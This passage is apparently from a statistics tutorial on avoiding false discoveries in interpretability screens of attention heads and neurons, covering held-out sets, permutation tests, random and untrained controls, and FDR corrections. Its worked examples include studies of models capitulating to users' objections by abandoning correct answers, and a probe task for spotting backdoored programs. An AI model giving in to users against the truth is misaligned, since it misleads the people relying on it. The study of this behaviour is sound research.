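Researchers rarely know the right k, layer or threshold in advance. If they try several settings on the confirmation set and report the best, they have made another selection on noisy scores. Suppose ten settings give equally good lists, and each list's score has a standard error of 0.014 nats on the confirmation set. The best list will look about 0.02 nats better than it is if the noise is independent, and the bias will be somewhat smaller if the lists overlap. A third set, often called a validation or calibration set, avoids this. The researcher ranks components on the discovery set, compares settings on the validation set and measures only the chosen list on the confirmation set.

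*What Would Falsify It?* uses 202 items to develop the method and choose the layer, 298 to check that the code works, and 1,616 for the test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* sets aside 16 prompts from each of two evidence levels to decide whether the search should include heads in the middle layers. A set this small can support a coarse decision like that one, but it can't support choosing between close alternatives.

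*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), which tests whether internal measurements of a model are good enough to act on, includes a task of detecting hidden backdoors in programs from a model's activations. Erramilli trained probes on 500 pairs of programs, chose the layer on a second set of 200 pairs and tested on a third set of 744. The honest and backdoored versions of each program were always in the same set. On the pairs used to choose the layer, layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.935 and layer 20 had 0.929. On the test pairs, layer 20 did better, with 0.958 against 0.953. Erramilli kept layer 28 instead of choosing the layer by its test score, and reported the reversal separately. The difference is tiny here because there were few layers to choose from and many test pairs. Choosing among a thousand heads on 200 prompts would leave much more room for luck.

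### Cross-fitting and repeated splits

Cross-fitting uses every prompt for both selection and measurement. The researcher divides the prompts into two halves, selects components on the first half and measures them on the second, then swaps the halves and repeats, and averages the two measurements. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023), a paper on combining results from several splits, notes that statisticians also use cross-fitting to keep errors in auxiliary estimates from biasing the final estimate.

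The average estimates how well the selection procedure works with half the prompts, which is 0.133 nats in the running example with 400 prompts. It doesn't describe any single list, because the two halves usually select somewhat different heads. If the researcher publishes the list selected on all 400 prompts, the cross-fitted figure is too low, because that list has a true mean of 0.178. More folds reduce the gap. With five, each list is selected on 320 prompts and measured on the other 80, and the expected average is 0.165. If the researcher stores every component's effect on every prompt, the extra rounds of selection require running the model again only to measure joint effects.

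Split-half selection is a stricter method that keeps only the components that reach the top k in both halves of the prompts. In the example, about 11 heads do so, and practically all of them have a real effect, because a head with no effect has a 0.8% chance of getting into one list and less than a 0.01% chance of getting into both. But a head needs a high score in both halves to be selected, so both scores are inflated. The selected heads average 0.24 nats, although the true effect is 0.20. Agreement between the halves is good evidence that a head has an effect, but measuring the size of that effect without this bias requires a third set of prompts.

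The result of a single split depends on which prompts fell into which half. Repeating the split many times at random and averaging the results removes that dependence, and also shows how often each head gets selected. In the example, a real head reaches the top 24 on 200 prompts about two-thirds of the time. However, halves from different splits share prompts, so their results are correlated, and a thousand splits of 400 prompts contain no more information than the 400 prompts themselves. The spread across splits is therefore not a standard error. *Rank-transformed subsampling* develops valid tests for repeated splits.

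### Three staged screens from 2026

Erramilli screened all 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B for a copying task. Each prompt lists three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one of the letters. The model should continue with the matching colour. The score is the margin by which the model prefers the right colour to the other two. The first version of the study required the model to choose correctly on 95% of prompts. The model reached 92.97%, so Erramilli stopped before looking at any head. For the second version, Erramilli used new prompts and decided in advance that only those on which the model already preferred the right colour by a clear margin would be eligible.

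Erramilli then split the eligible prompts into separate groups by hash and worked through four steps. The first ranked the 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the right colour, which takes little compute to measure. The second ablated only the top 32, one at a time, on a different group of prompts. The third ranked those heads by the lower end of each effect's bootstrap interval, which penalizes noisy scores, and kept eight, with at most two per layer. The fourth ablated all eight together on 256 confirmation prompts.

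The margin fell by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for eight control heads from the same layers. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.05 to 3.52. Luck in selection can't explain this difference, because none of the 256 prompts had influenced the choice of heads. The first step may have missed heads that matter without attending to the right colour, so the list of eight may be incomplete. The result also applies only to eligible prompts. On unfiltered prompts, the model's top prediction was the right colour 24% of the time.

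Another of Erramilli's experiments shows that a valid confirmation may hold only for the setting tested. Erramilli tested a method for choosing which heads of GPT-2 small to ablate to weaken the model's preference for the right name by a target amount. In a pilot with several targets, the method beat both its main rival and doing nothing only at a target of one logit. Erramilli disclosed this and tested that target on 512 new prompts, where the method's error was 10.9% lower than that of doing nothing. In a later check at a target of half a logit, it was 46.2% higher. The 10.9% figure is unbiased for the chosen target but a poor guide to the others.

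Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked for heads that cause a temporary mistake. Early in training, Pythia models do worse than chance at indirect object identification. They give the repeated name ("John" in the earlier example) a higher probability than the right one ("Mary"), although neither name is usually their top prediction. Dahiya and Blondin gave four groups of prompts separate roles:

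- On the selection prompts, they replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if this made the right name more probable and also improved its margin over the stronger of two wrong names.
- On the validation prompts, they ranked the remaining heads and then froze the set.
- From a third group, in which no name repeats, they computed each head's average output to use as its replacement.
- On the evaluation prompts, they replaced all the frozen heads at once and measured the effect.

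The third and fourth groups share no names or templates. In the official 160-million-parameter model, 21 of 144 heads passed the first stage. Passing is weak evidence by itself, because that stage checked only whether each change was positive, and a head with no effect would pass one such test half the time. The frozen set also contained 21 heads, so the ranking doesn't seem to have removed any. The evidence comes from the evaluation prompts, where replacing the heads raised the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 0.80. In three other models the gain was 0.18 to 0.38.

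These confirmation results are less precise than one would expect from the number of prompts. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.80 is 0.66 to 0.96 if the bootstrap resamples only name pairs, but 0.53 to 1.13 if it also resamples templates, of which there were only three. When Dahiya and Blondin measured the same heads on other held-out prompts, to compare these heads with matched control sets, the gain was 1.09.

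For another claim in the same paper, they did not separate selection from measurement. To find the head that corrects the mistake later in training, they replaced each head of the trained model in turn and picked the one whose replacement did the most damage, lowering the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. They call this effect "selection-conditioned" because they used the same measurement to pick the head. A drop that large is probably not mostly luck, but its exact size is uncertain. As independent evidence, they copied the head's trained parameters into the early model, which closed 35% of the gap between the early and final logit differences.

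Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used cross-fitting in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. They wanted to know which turns the models attend to when they answer. Averaging over all heads would have included many that do something else, so they selected the heads that attend most to the letters. They split the conversations into odd and even halves, ranked the heads in each half by attention to the letters, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of that attention. They then measured each set only on the other half. In an experiment with ten games per conversation, this selected 15 heads in each half for each Qwen model and 17 for each Gemma model. All ten games of a conversation stayed in the same half, because earlier games can affect later ones.

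Xue and colleagues found that letting the model reason before it answered made it weigh all the letters almost equally, while the attention of the final step stayed concentrated on the first and last letters. Selecting heads for high attention to the letters would mainly inflate the total attention, whereas this finding is about how attention is distributed over positions, so it would probably have held without a split. But the split had little downside, since every conversation still contributed to the measurement. The bootstrap intervals for changes between early and late games were computed with the lists of heads fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty about which heads would be selected on another sample.

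### How a confirmation set stops being independent

Replacement values can contain information from the confirmation prompts. When Dahiya and Blondin measured the head that corrects the mistake, they replaced its output with its average over the evaluation prompts, so each prompt contributed to its own replacement value. If the average covers N prompts, this multiplies the change in the head's output by 1 − 1/N, making it 5% too small for 20 prompts and 0.3% too small for 300. The head therefore looks slightly less important than it is.

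Replacements that use the labels are riskier. A researcher may compute the direction that best separates two classes of prompts and then remove it from the model's activations. If the researcher computed the direction from the confirmation prompts and their labels, it also fits the noise in those prompts, and removing it will tend to look more effective than it is. Dahiya and Blondin tested such a direction on the same 300 prompts they had used to compute it. Removing it made the model's mistake worse, contrary to the hypothesis they were testing, so this kind of leak is unlikely to have produced the result.

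The most common way to lose independence is to select again after seeing the confirmation scores. In the running example with an even split, suppose the researcher drops the heads that score below two standard errors on the confirmation half and reports the mean of the rest. About 13 heads remain, nearly all of them real, but their mean on that half is 0.22 nats, above their true mean of 0.20. The researcher should either keep the dropped heads in the reported average or measure the remaining ones on new prompts. Changing k, swapping the metric or removing an awkward template after a weak result causes the same problem.

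Such a choice can also go unnoticed in the code. In the GPT-2 small experiments, Erramilli intended each method to pick one set of heads and apply it to every test prompt. An audit found that the metric instead allowed a different set for each prompt, chosen with knowledge of the outcome. Erramilli corrected the metric before looking at the validation and test results, so the held-out prompts were still usable.

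## Finding what chance alone would produce

Measuring components on a confirmation set shows how large their effects are. A researcher may also want to know whether the best score on the discovery set is higher than chance would produce, for instance when there are too few prompts to split. The formula for the expected maximum gives a rough answer, but it assumes normal noise with the same standard error for every component. A permutation test needs neither assumption. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels relative to the activations and reruns the whole screen, many times over. The resulting scores form the null distribution, which shows what scores to expect if no component carried information about the label.

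### The permutation test

Suppose a researcher has scored 1,024 heads by how well a probe on each one separates true statements from false ones. The test has five steps:

1. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, within any groups that must stay intact.
2. Rescore every head with the shuffled labels. This includes retraining the probes and repeating any choice of layer or setting that went into the real scores.
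3. Record only the highest score among all the heads.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times.
5. Compare the real highest score with the 95th percentile of the recorded ones.

Statisticians call the recorded number the max-statistic. The comparison also gives a p-value:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of shuffled runs, and k is the number of those runs whose highest score matches or beats the real one. If 3 of 200 runs do, p = 4/201, or 0.02. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible labellings. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real run is equally likely to take any place among the B + 1 runs, so it comes first with a probability of 1/(B + 1), which is the lowest p-value the test can give. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, points out that 20 random draws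 are enough to get below 0.05. But so few draws give a coarse estimate. Even with 200 runs, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.015, and reducing that to 0.002 takes 10,000 runs.

Recording the highest score accounts for the number of heads. If no head carries any information, some head passes the 95th percentile only when the highest one does, which happens 5% of the time. The family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests, is therefore 5%. The researcher can count every head above the threshold as a discovery, not only the best one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and allows a small share of the discoveries to be false.

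The Bonferroni correction is a simpler way to control the same error rate. It divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads with normal noise, this gives a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors. But heads scored on the same prompts share some noise. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between heads, the 95th percentile of the highest score is only about 3.5 standard errors. A permutation test gives this lower threshold, as long as each run applies one shuffle to all the heads.

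Patching and ablation screens often have no labels to shuffle, but a researcher who has stored every head's effect on every prompt can randomly reverse signs instead. In each repetition, a coin toss for each prompt determines whether to multiply the effects of all heads on that prompt by −1. The researcher then averages each head's effects across prompts again and records the highest average. This takes no further runs of the model. The method assumes that, for a head with no effect on average, a change of a given size is as likely to be positive as negative.

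### Which labels may trade places

Permutation tests assume exchangeability, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, every shuffled labelling is as likely as the real one. Grouped prompts can break this assumption. Suppose a researcher has ten statements about each of 20 people, and all the statements about a person have the same label. The data contain 20 independent labels, not 200. Shuffling labels between individual statements would give each person a mixture of labels. The scores would then vary too little between shuffled runs, and the threshold would be too low. The researcher should instead shuffle labels between people, so that all the statements about a person still share one label.

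In other datasets the label varies within each group. For example, a model may give in to a user's objection in one conversation and hold firm in another about the same question. It gives in more often on hard questions, and many heads may carry information about which question the user asked. If the researcher shuffled outcomes across all questions, a head that only distinguished hard questions from easy ones would score higher on the real outcomes than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling within each question prevents this, because such a head then scores equally well on both.

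*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked the attention heads of 13 models by how strongly their outputs respond when a user states a false belief, and separately by how strongly they respond to a false statement on its own. The two lists had many heads in common. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 on each list shared 13, while two random lists of 15 would share about one on average.

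Some of that overlap could arise because both kinds of prompt affect the same layers. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer. If each list had five heads from each of the same three layers, the lists would share about nine heads on average even if the heads within each layer were picked at random. Pandey therefore shuffled head labels only within layers, which keeps the number of top heads in each layer the same. In all eight models tested this way, none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real overlap.

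Two lists may also overlap more than this null distribution predicts because a head with unusually large outputs may reach the top of any list. When Pandey replaced the false statements with a task that involved no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. An overlap of 5 would still be significant against two random lists (p ≈ 0.002), although those heads have nothing to do with detecting errors. The overlap of 13 should therefore be compared with 5 rather than with the 1 expected from random lists.

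### A scan of attention heads in eight models

In their preprint *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, independent researchers Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used a permutation test to look for heads that show whether a model is about to capitulate, that is, replace a correct answer with a wrong one because the user objects. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. From 568 trivia questions, they kept those that each model answered correctly. They then objected in four ways: doubting the answer, citing an expert, expressing distress and appealing to what other people think. Another language model graded the second answer.

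For each head, they took the average difference between its outputs when the model capitulated and when the model held firm on the same question. They used this difference as a direction for telling the two outcomes apart, and scored the head by the direction's AUROC on questions left out of that calculation. Leaving questions out keeps the direction from fitting noise in the test questions, but it does not correct for picking the best of several hundred heads. To correct for that selection, they shuffled the outcomes within each question 200 times and recorded the highest AUROC in each run. The table gives the 95th percentile of those maxima as the max-null. It also gives the number of questions that produced both outcomes, since only those contribute to the scores.

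| Model | Usable questions | Heads | Best-head AUROC | Max-null | Heads above max-null |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-0.5B | 17 | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 61 | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen-3B | 66 | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen-7B | 75 | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 61 | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama-1B | 84 | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama-3B | 84 | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
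| Llama-8B | 84 | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

In four of the eight models, no head beat the max-null. AUROCs alone would be misleading. The best head in Qwen-0.5B scored 0.742, higher than the 0.716 of the best head in Llama-8B, but Qwen-0.5B had only 17 usable questions, and with so few, shuffled labels produce a head that good about one time in 20.

In the other four models, the best head beat the max-null by 0.006 to 0.019. Margins this small can depend on details of the test, because 200 runs give only a rough estimate of the 95th percentile. For a related test that used 20 shuffles, Aamir and Bin Adil found that the thresholds moved by up to 0.02 even with a fixed random seed, because their program processed the questions in a different order each time.

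Testing eight models also gives eight chances of a false alarm. If no model contained an informative head and the results were independent, there would be a 34% chance of at least one model passing. Aamir and Bin Adil dismiss the result for Qwen-3B, which passed by 0.006, as noise, and note that its three heads are scattered over layers 2, 29 and 35 of 36. Chance is unlikely to explain all four passes, since it would produce four or more in fewer than one in 2,000 such studies. That figure is approximate because the results are not fully independent: the models were tested on the same questions, and Meta made the two smaller Llama models from the largest one.

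The researchers also looked for a direction in the residual stream at each layer. The best head had a higher AUROC than the best layer in seven of the eight models. The best of several hundred heads benefits more from luck than the best of about 30 layers, so this does not show that single heads carry a clearer signal. In Llama-1B, for example, the best head reached 0.645 and the best layer 0.569, yet no head beat the max-null.

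The test does not remove the winner's curse, so the 0.840 in Qwen-7B is probably still too high.

### Heads with unequal noise

Before collecting data, Aamir and Bin Adil had committed to a stricter rule. Besides beating the max-null, a head had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 and beat its own threshold, which they set at the mean of that head's shuffled scores plus two standard deviations. Only Qwen-3B satisfied this rule, although they considered its result noise. The best head in Qwen-7B failed because its own threshold was 0.924, even though the threshold for the best of all 784 heads was 0.821.

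A threshold for one head should normally be lower than a threshold for the best of 784, because the highest score in a run is never below that head's score. In Qwen-7B, however, 150 heads had individual thresholds above the best-of-784 threshold. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy tails, meaning that the shuffled scores contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so the mean and standard deviation describe them badly. The spread was also unusually wide, with the median head's threshold implying a standard deviation of about 0.11 in Qwen-7B, compared with 0.054 in Qwen-3B. Unusually low scores also increase the standard deviation, which raises the threshold without making high scores more likely.

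They ruled out the possibility that the best head gave erratic results because it was nearly inactive, since its outputs were about twice as large as the median head's. They kept the original rule for their main result because they had fixed it in advance, but also reported the comparison with the max-null. They recommend dropping the single-head threshold in future scans.

Unequal noise also affects the max-statistic, because the noisiest heads produce most of the highest scores. Suppose none of 1,000 heads carries information, and the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 for 900 heads and 0.10 for the other 100. With normal, independent noise, the 95th percentile of the highest score is 0.83, and it depends almost entirely on the 100 noisier heads. A quieter head would have to score more than six of its own standard deviations above 0.5 to pass. The family-wise error rate is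 still 5%, but the test will miss most quiet heads that carry a signal.

A standardised maximum treats the heads more evenly. For each head, the researcher subtracts the mean of its shuffled scores and divides by their standard deviation, then takes the highest standardised score in each run. In the example, the threshold for every head becomes 3.9 standard deviations above its mean, or an AUROC of 0.69 for a quiet head and 0.89 for a noisy one. In Qwen-7B, this might change which head ranks first. If the shuffled scores of the best head average 0.5, its threshold of 0.924 implies a standard deviation of 0.21, and its score of 0.840 is only 1.6 standard deviations above chance.

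A standardised maximum is not ideal for heavy-tailed scores, because heavy tails distort the standard deviation. Minimum p-values don't use the standard deviation. The researcher gives each head a p-value by ranking its score among its own shuffled scores, then takes the lowest p-value in each run instead of the highest score. This requires many more runs. With 784 heads and 200 shuffles, almost every shuffled run contains some head at its own highest score, so the real run cannot look unusual. If the heads are independent, the test needs at least 784/0.05 runs, or about 16,000. That may be feasible with stored activations and a simple score, but not if every run retrains hundreds of large probes.

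All of these tests are valid if the researcher picks one beforehand. Trying several and reporting the one that favours the selected heads would be another uncorrected selection.

### What a significant score may reflect

Aamir and Bin Adil caution readers about the head counts they report. Heads in layer 0, the first layer, have mixed the input token embeddings only once, so they should not be able to represent whether the model is about to capitulate. Yet 57% of the layer-0 heads in Qwen-7B exceed their own thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. About 2% of heads would do so if there were no signal and the noise were normally distributed.

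The wording of the objections probably explains part of this. Each question appears once with each kind of objection, so two conversations about the same question with different outcomes always contain different objections. Some objections also change answers more often than others. Qwen-7B changed its answer to 49 questions only after simple doubt and to 15 only after expressions of distress. A head that only distinguishes the two wordings can therefore partly predict the outcome.

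Shuffling the outcomes breaks this link and every other link between activations and outcomes, so a significant result shows that some link exists, but not which one. To rule out wording as the explanation, the researcher would have to shuffle outcomes among conversations that share both the question and the kind of objection, and this dataset has only one conversation for each such combination. A better design would use several wordings of each objection for every question, and compare only conversations with exactly the same wording across questions or sampled answers.

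As a later check, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each kind of objection, this time without matching questions. All 46 pairs of directions they could compare within models had positive cosine similarity. This suggests that the main direction does more than detect wording, although the similarity was as low as 0.10 for one pair in Qwen-7B.

Aamir and Bin Adil also tested whether the models use this information. In the residual stream of Qwen-1.5B, the capitulation direction had an AUROC of 0.632, above its threshold of 0.580. Removing that direction on held-out questions changed the capitulation rate by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −5.9 to +2.1). In Qwen-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, the change was −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2). In Llama-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, the change was +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8). Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's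 quality, not its significance, predicts whether the direction has a causal effect. Three models are too few to establish this, and the intervals for the two Qwen models overlap.

### Random sets of components

Instead of the labels, a researcher can randomise the choice of components or the weights of the network. The three null distributions support different conclusions:

| Randomised part | What rejecting the null hypothesis shows |
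| --- | --- |
| Labels | The component's activity or effect is related to the label |
| Choice of components | The selected set matters more than other sets of the same size |
| Weights of the network | The result depends on what the network learned in training |

A random-set control compares the effect of the selected components with the effects of random sets of the same size. It is informative only on fresh prompts. On the discovery set, the selected k components have a higher average score than any other k components because the researcher chose them for their high scores.

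The earlier example with 100 prompts shows how misleading the comparison can be. If none of the 1,024 heads has any effect, the top 24 still average 0.24 nats on the discovery set. Random sets of 24 average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The selected heads are about 12 standard deviations above that average, so they will beat every random set the researcher draws. On new prompts, they will beat only about half. Erramilli compared eight copying heads with eight control heads on 256 confirmation prompts, so the copying heads did not have this advantage from selection.

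If no fresh prompts are available, the researcher can repeat the selection in every shuffled run and compare the real top k with the shuffled top k. This can also be more sensitive than testing the single best component. When 24 heads in the example have a true effect of 0.2 nats and there are 100 prompts, the best head passes the 95th percentile of the max-statistic a little over half the time. The mean of the top 24 passes the 95th percentile of the shuffled means about nine times in ten. But the top-k test shows only that some heads have an effect, and 14 of the 24 selected heads are still false positives.

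Random sets can have very uneven effects. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied the 147,456 MLP neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on program code. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the for loop, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons that responded most when the element appeared in its normal role rather than, say, inside a comment. For 16 of these elements, the grammar fixes the next token at certain positions. Wilam set the selected neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted those tokens.

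At the end of the model's main training phase, removing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing an average random set of the same size. The selected neurons did more damage than that average for 14 of the 16 elements. Most random sets did little harm, but a few included neurons that the model depends on heavily. These few sets dominated the standard deviation, which kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. A statement such as "five standard deviations above random" would therefore have depended on how many sets Wilam drew.

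Wilam also ranked each selected set among 320 random ones, which requires no standard deviation. For 8 of the 16 elements, the selected neurons did more damage than all 320 random sets, so p = 1/321, or 0.0031. These results remain significant after a Holm correction, which compares the lowest of the 16 p-values with 0.05/16 (0.003125), the next with 0.05/15 and so on. 320 random sets are only just enough to meet the first limit, and with 300, no element could have passed. Ranking is also a stricter test than comparing with the average, which is why 8 elements pass instead of 14.

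Wilam seems to have measured this damage on the same prompts used to select the neurons. This overlap matters less than in most screens, because Wilam selected neurons by their activations, not by the damage they cause. The selection scores were also very reliable. Two separately generated sets of prompts gave almost the same profile of responses across neurons, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986.

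Random sets should match the selected set on properties that affect the outcome but are unrelated to the claim. Basile and colleagues matched theirs by layer. Pandey also matched by the size of each head's output weights, because removing a head with large outputs disturbs the model more, whatever the head does. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the 24 heads shared by the two lists shifted the logit difference by 0.45, compared with 0.01 for random heads matched only in number and 0.31 for heads with equally large weights. The size of the weights could account for about two-thirds of the effect. It accounts for much less in Gemma-2-2B, where the corresponding shifts were 3.91, 0.22 and 0.61.

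### Untrained networks

A screen can score higher than both shuffled labels and random sets and still find something that was there before training. To test for this, the researcher runs the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after a brain scan of a dead fish, gives a comparable example using BERT, an older language model. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and searched its layers for activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. Without correcting for the number of tests, they found many "significant" correlations. A probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences that were not in its training data.

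Each correlation in this example is weak, and the researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them. The probe's success is a different problem, because a network with random weights still turns each word into its own vector and passes a mixture of those vectors from layer to layer. A probe can learn which mixtures contain words such as "terrible" and will then beat shuffled labels on any number of fresh prompts, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

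Wilam tested probes on OpenCoder-1.5B that classified whether a Python token appeared in its normal role. With shuffled labels, their accuracy was 50%. With the real labels, their median accuracy on an untrained version of the model was 65% for the residual stream and 80% for the MLP neurons. For the trained model, it was above 99%. A researcher who found 80% accuracy in a trained model and compared it only with 50% would credit training with a result that random weights can also produce.

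Selection can look reproducible even in an untrained network. Wilam picked the top 5% of neurons on each of two separately generated sets of prompts. Before any training, the two selections shared 28% of their neurons, compared with the 5% expected from random selection. In the first trained version of the network, they shared 84%.

A researcher can draw several untrained networks and use the same formula for the p-value, where B is now the number of networks. This works well for probes and sparse-autoencoder features, but it is less useful for ablation and patching, because an untrained network does not perform the task and so has no behaviour to damage or restore.

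Randomising only part of the network narrows down where a result comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such controls, including resetting a single block, using a partly trained version of the model and randomly rotating one layer's activations. A rotation preserves everything a linear probe could read from the whole layer, but it mixes the individual neurons. If the best rotated coordinate scores as high as the best real neuron, the information is in the layer, and there is no reason to single out that neuron.

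The baseline can be far from zero in a trained network too. Each attention head forms its output by mixing value vectors, one from each token so far. Earlier researchers had proposed removing the part of the output that points along the current token's own value vector. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured the similarity between the output and that vector in 5,408 heads from nine models. As a control, they replaced the current token's value vector with one from a random earlier token in the same text. The control similarity was 48% to 63% as large as the original, so about half of the original similarity reflects a direction that many of a head's value vectors share.

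In three of these models, they also tested whether the remaining similarity predicts how much the loss changes when that part of a head's output is removed. The rank correlations across heads were only 0.19 to 0.28, perhaps partly because the measured changes are noisy. When they measured each head's change separately on two halves of the text, the two sets of measurements correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2, but at 0.42 and 0.53 in the two Pythia models.

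## Limiting the share of false discoveries

The max-statistic keeps the probability of even one false discovery at 5%. Some claims need that much protection. For others it is too strict, and the researcher misses many components that matter. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of discoveries that are false. If R is the number of components that a screen reports as discoveries, and V is the number of those that have no effect, then

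family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate (FDR) = E[V / R], where V / R counts as 0 if R is 0

If no component has an effect, every discovery is false, so V / R is 1 whenever there are any discoveries, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. If some components do have effects, the FDR is no higher than the family-wise error rate and often far lower.

The choice between controlling the family-wise error rate and the FDR depends on how the result will be used. A paper that names one head as the source of a behaviour is wrong if that head is a false discovery, so it should control the family-wise error rate. A researcher who wants a list of heads for further tests loses only some time on each false one. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for new drugs, where the aim is to find as many candidates as possible without burdening the next phase with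 too many false leads. If the next phase takes little compute, an FDR of 10% or 20% may be reasonable.

The FDR is an average over repeated screens. At an FDR of 5%, one list of 20 heads may contain no false discoveries and another may contain four. The guarantee also applies only to the list as a whole. Suppose 19 of the 20 heads are in the middle layers, where the researcher expected them, and one is in the first layer. The chance that the first-layer head is a false discovery may be well above 5%, which matters if the paper concentrates on that head because it is surprising.

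### Bonferroni and Holm

All the rules below start from one p-value per component. With m components, the Bonferroni correction reports those with p ≤ α/m, where α is the permitted family-wise error rate, usually 0.05. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, relaxed the limit step by step:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
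3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit, and report all the components before it.

To prove this, suppose m₀ of the m components have no effect. When Holm's procedure first reports one of these, it can have reported at most m − m₀ others, so the p-value limit at that step is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ components has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α. This bound holds however the scores depend on each other. Holm therefore recommends the procedure wherever people use Bonferroni, since it never reports fewer components.

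Holm's procedure detects many more effects than Bonferroni only if a large share of the null hypotheses are false. In Holm's example with ten tests, four true effects are zero, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure does so 57% of the time. In a screen of 1,024 heads where 13 pass, the p-value limit rises only from 0.05/1,024 to 0.05/1,011.

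### Benjamini–Hochberg

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m.
3. Report the components at ranks 1 to i.

The search in step 2 must cover the whole list. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 and q = 0.05, the lower p-value is above its limit of 0.025, but the higher one is below its limit of 0.05, so both count as discoveries.

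Benjamini and Hochberg applied the rule to a trial of two treatments for heart attacks that had compared 15 outcomes. The four lowest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. The fourth was for a reduction in deaths, which the trial's report had announced without any correction. Only the first three outcomes pass Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033. Under BH the limit at rank 4 is 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013, so the reduction in deaths passes as well.

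BH adapts to the data because each additional low p-value raises the limit for the rest. At a threshold of t, at most m × t components are expected to pass by chance. If R components pass, m × t / R is a cautious estimate of the false share, and BH uses the highest threshold at which this estimate is no more than q.

The original proof requires independent scores, and scores from the same prompts are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that BH also works under a form of positive dependence. This includes one-sided tests on normally distributed scores with noise that is never negatively correlated. For any other dependence, they replace q with

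q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

The divisor is 7.5 for 1,024 heads and 11.1 for the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. Negative correlations are plausible because neurons can respond in opposite directions to the same prompt, but the stricter version protects against patterns of dependence that are unlikely in practice. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that produces one such worst case "quite bizarre".

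### The rules applied to the running example

The table shows what each rule finds on average in the running example, where 24 of 1,024 heads have a true effect of 0.2 nats. The p-values are one-sided because only damage to the model's performance counts.

| Rule | Real heads, 100 prompts | False heads, 100 prompts | Real heads, 400 prompts | False heads, 400 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
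| p < 0.05, no correction | 15 | 50 | 24 | 50 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 0.7 | 0.05 | 13 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli at 5% | 0.3 | under 0.01 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 1 |

Without a correction, more prompts reveal the remaining real heads but do not remove the 50 false ones.

With 100 prompts, no correction can reliably separate the real heads from the others, because the real effects are two standard errors in size and dozens of heads with no effect score nearly as high. BH reports no heads in about 44% of such screens, and usually only one or two in the rest. With 400 prompts, BH finds 20 of the 24 real heads and one false head, because the many low p-values lower its threshold from Bonferroni's 3.9 standard errors to about 3.1. Raising q to 20% adds about two real heads and four false ones. Holm's procedure usually finds the same 13 heads as Bonferroni,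 and finds one more in about one of every 30 screens.

A fixed k controls neither error rate. In this example, the false share of the top 24 is 58% with 100 prompts and 13% with 400. The value of k limits only the number of heads to study later. A researcher who has time for only ten can run BH first and then study the ten highest-scoring discoveries, or all of them if there are fewer.

Correlation between components makes the outcome of a single screen less predictable, even when BH keeps the average false share within its limit. Suppose the 1,000 ineffective components in the example are neurons in 100 groups of ten exact duplicates. With 400 prompts, most screens contain no false discoveries, but about one in seven contains ten or more. The average false share is still below 5%. Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features often have near-duplicates, so it helps to report how many separate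 clusters the discoveries form.

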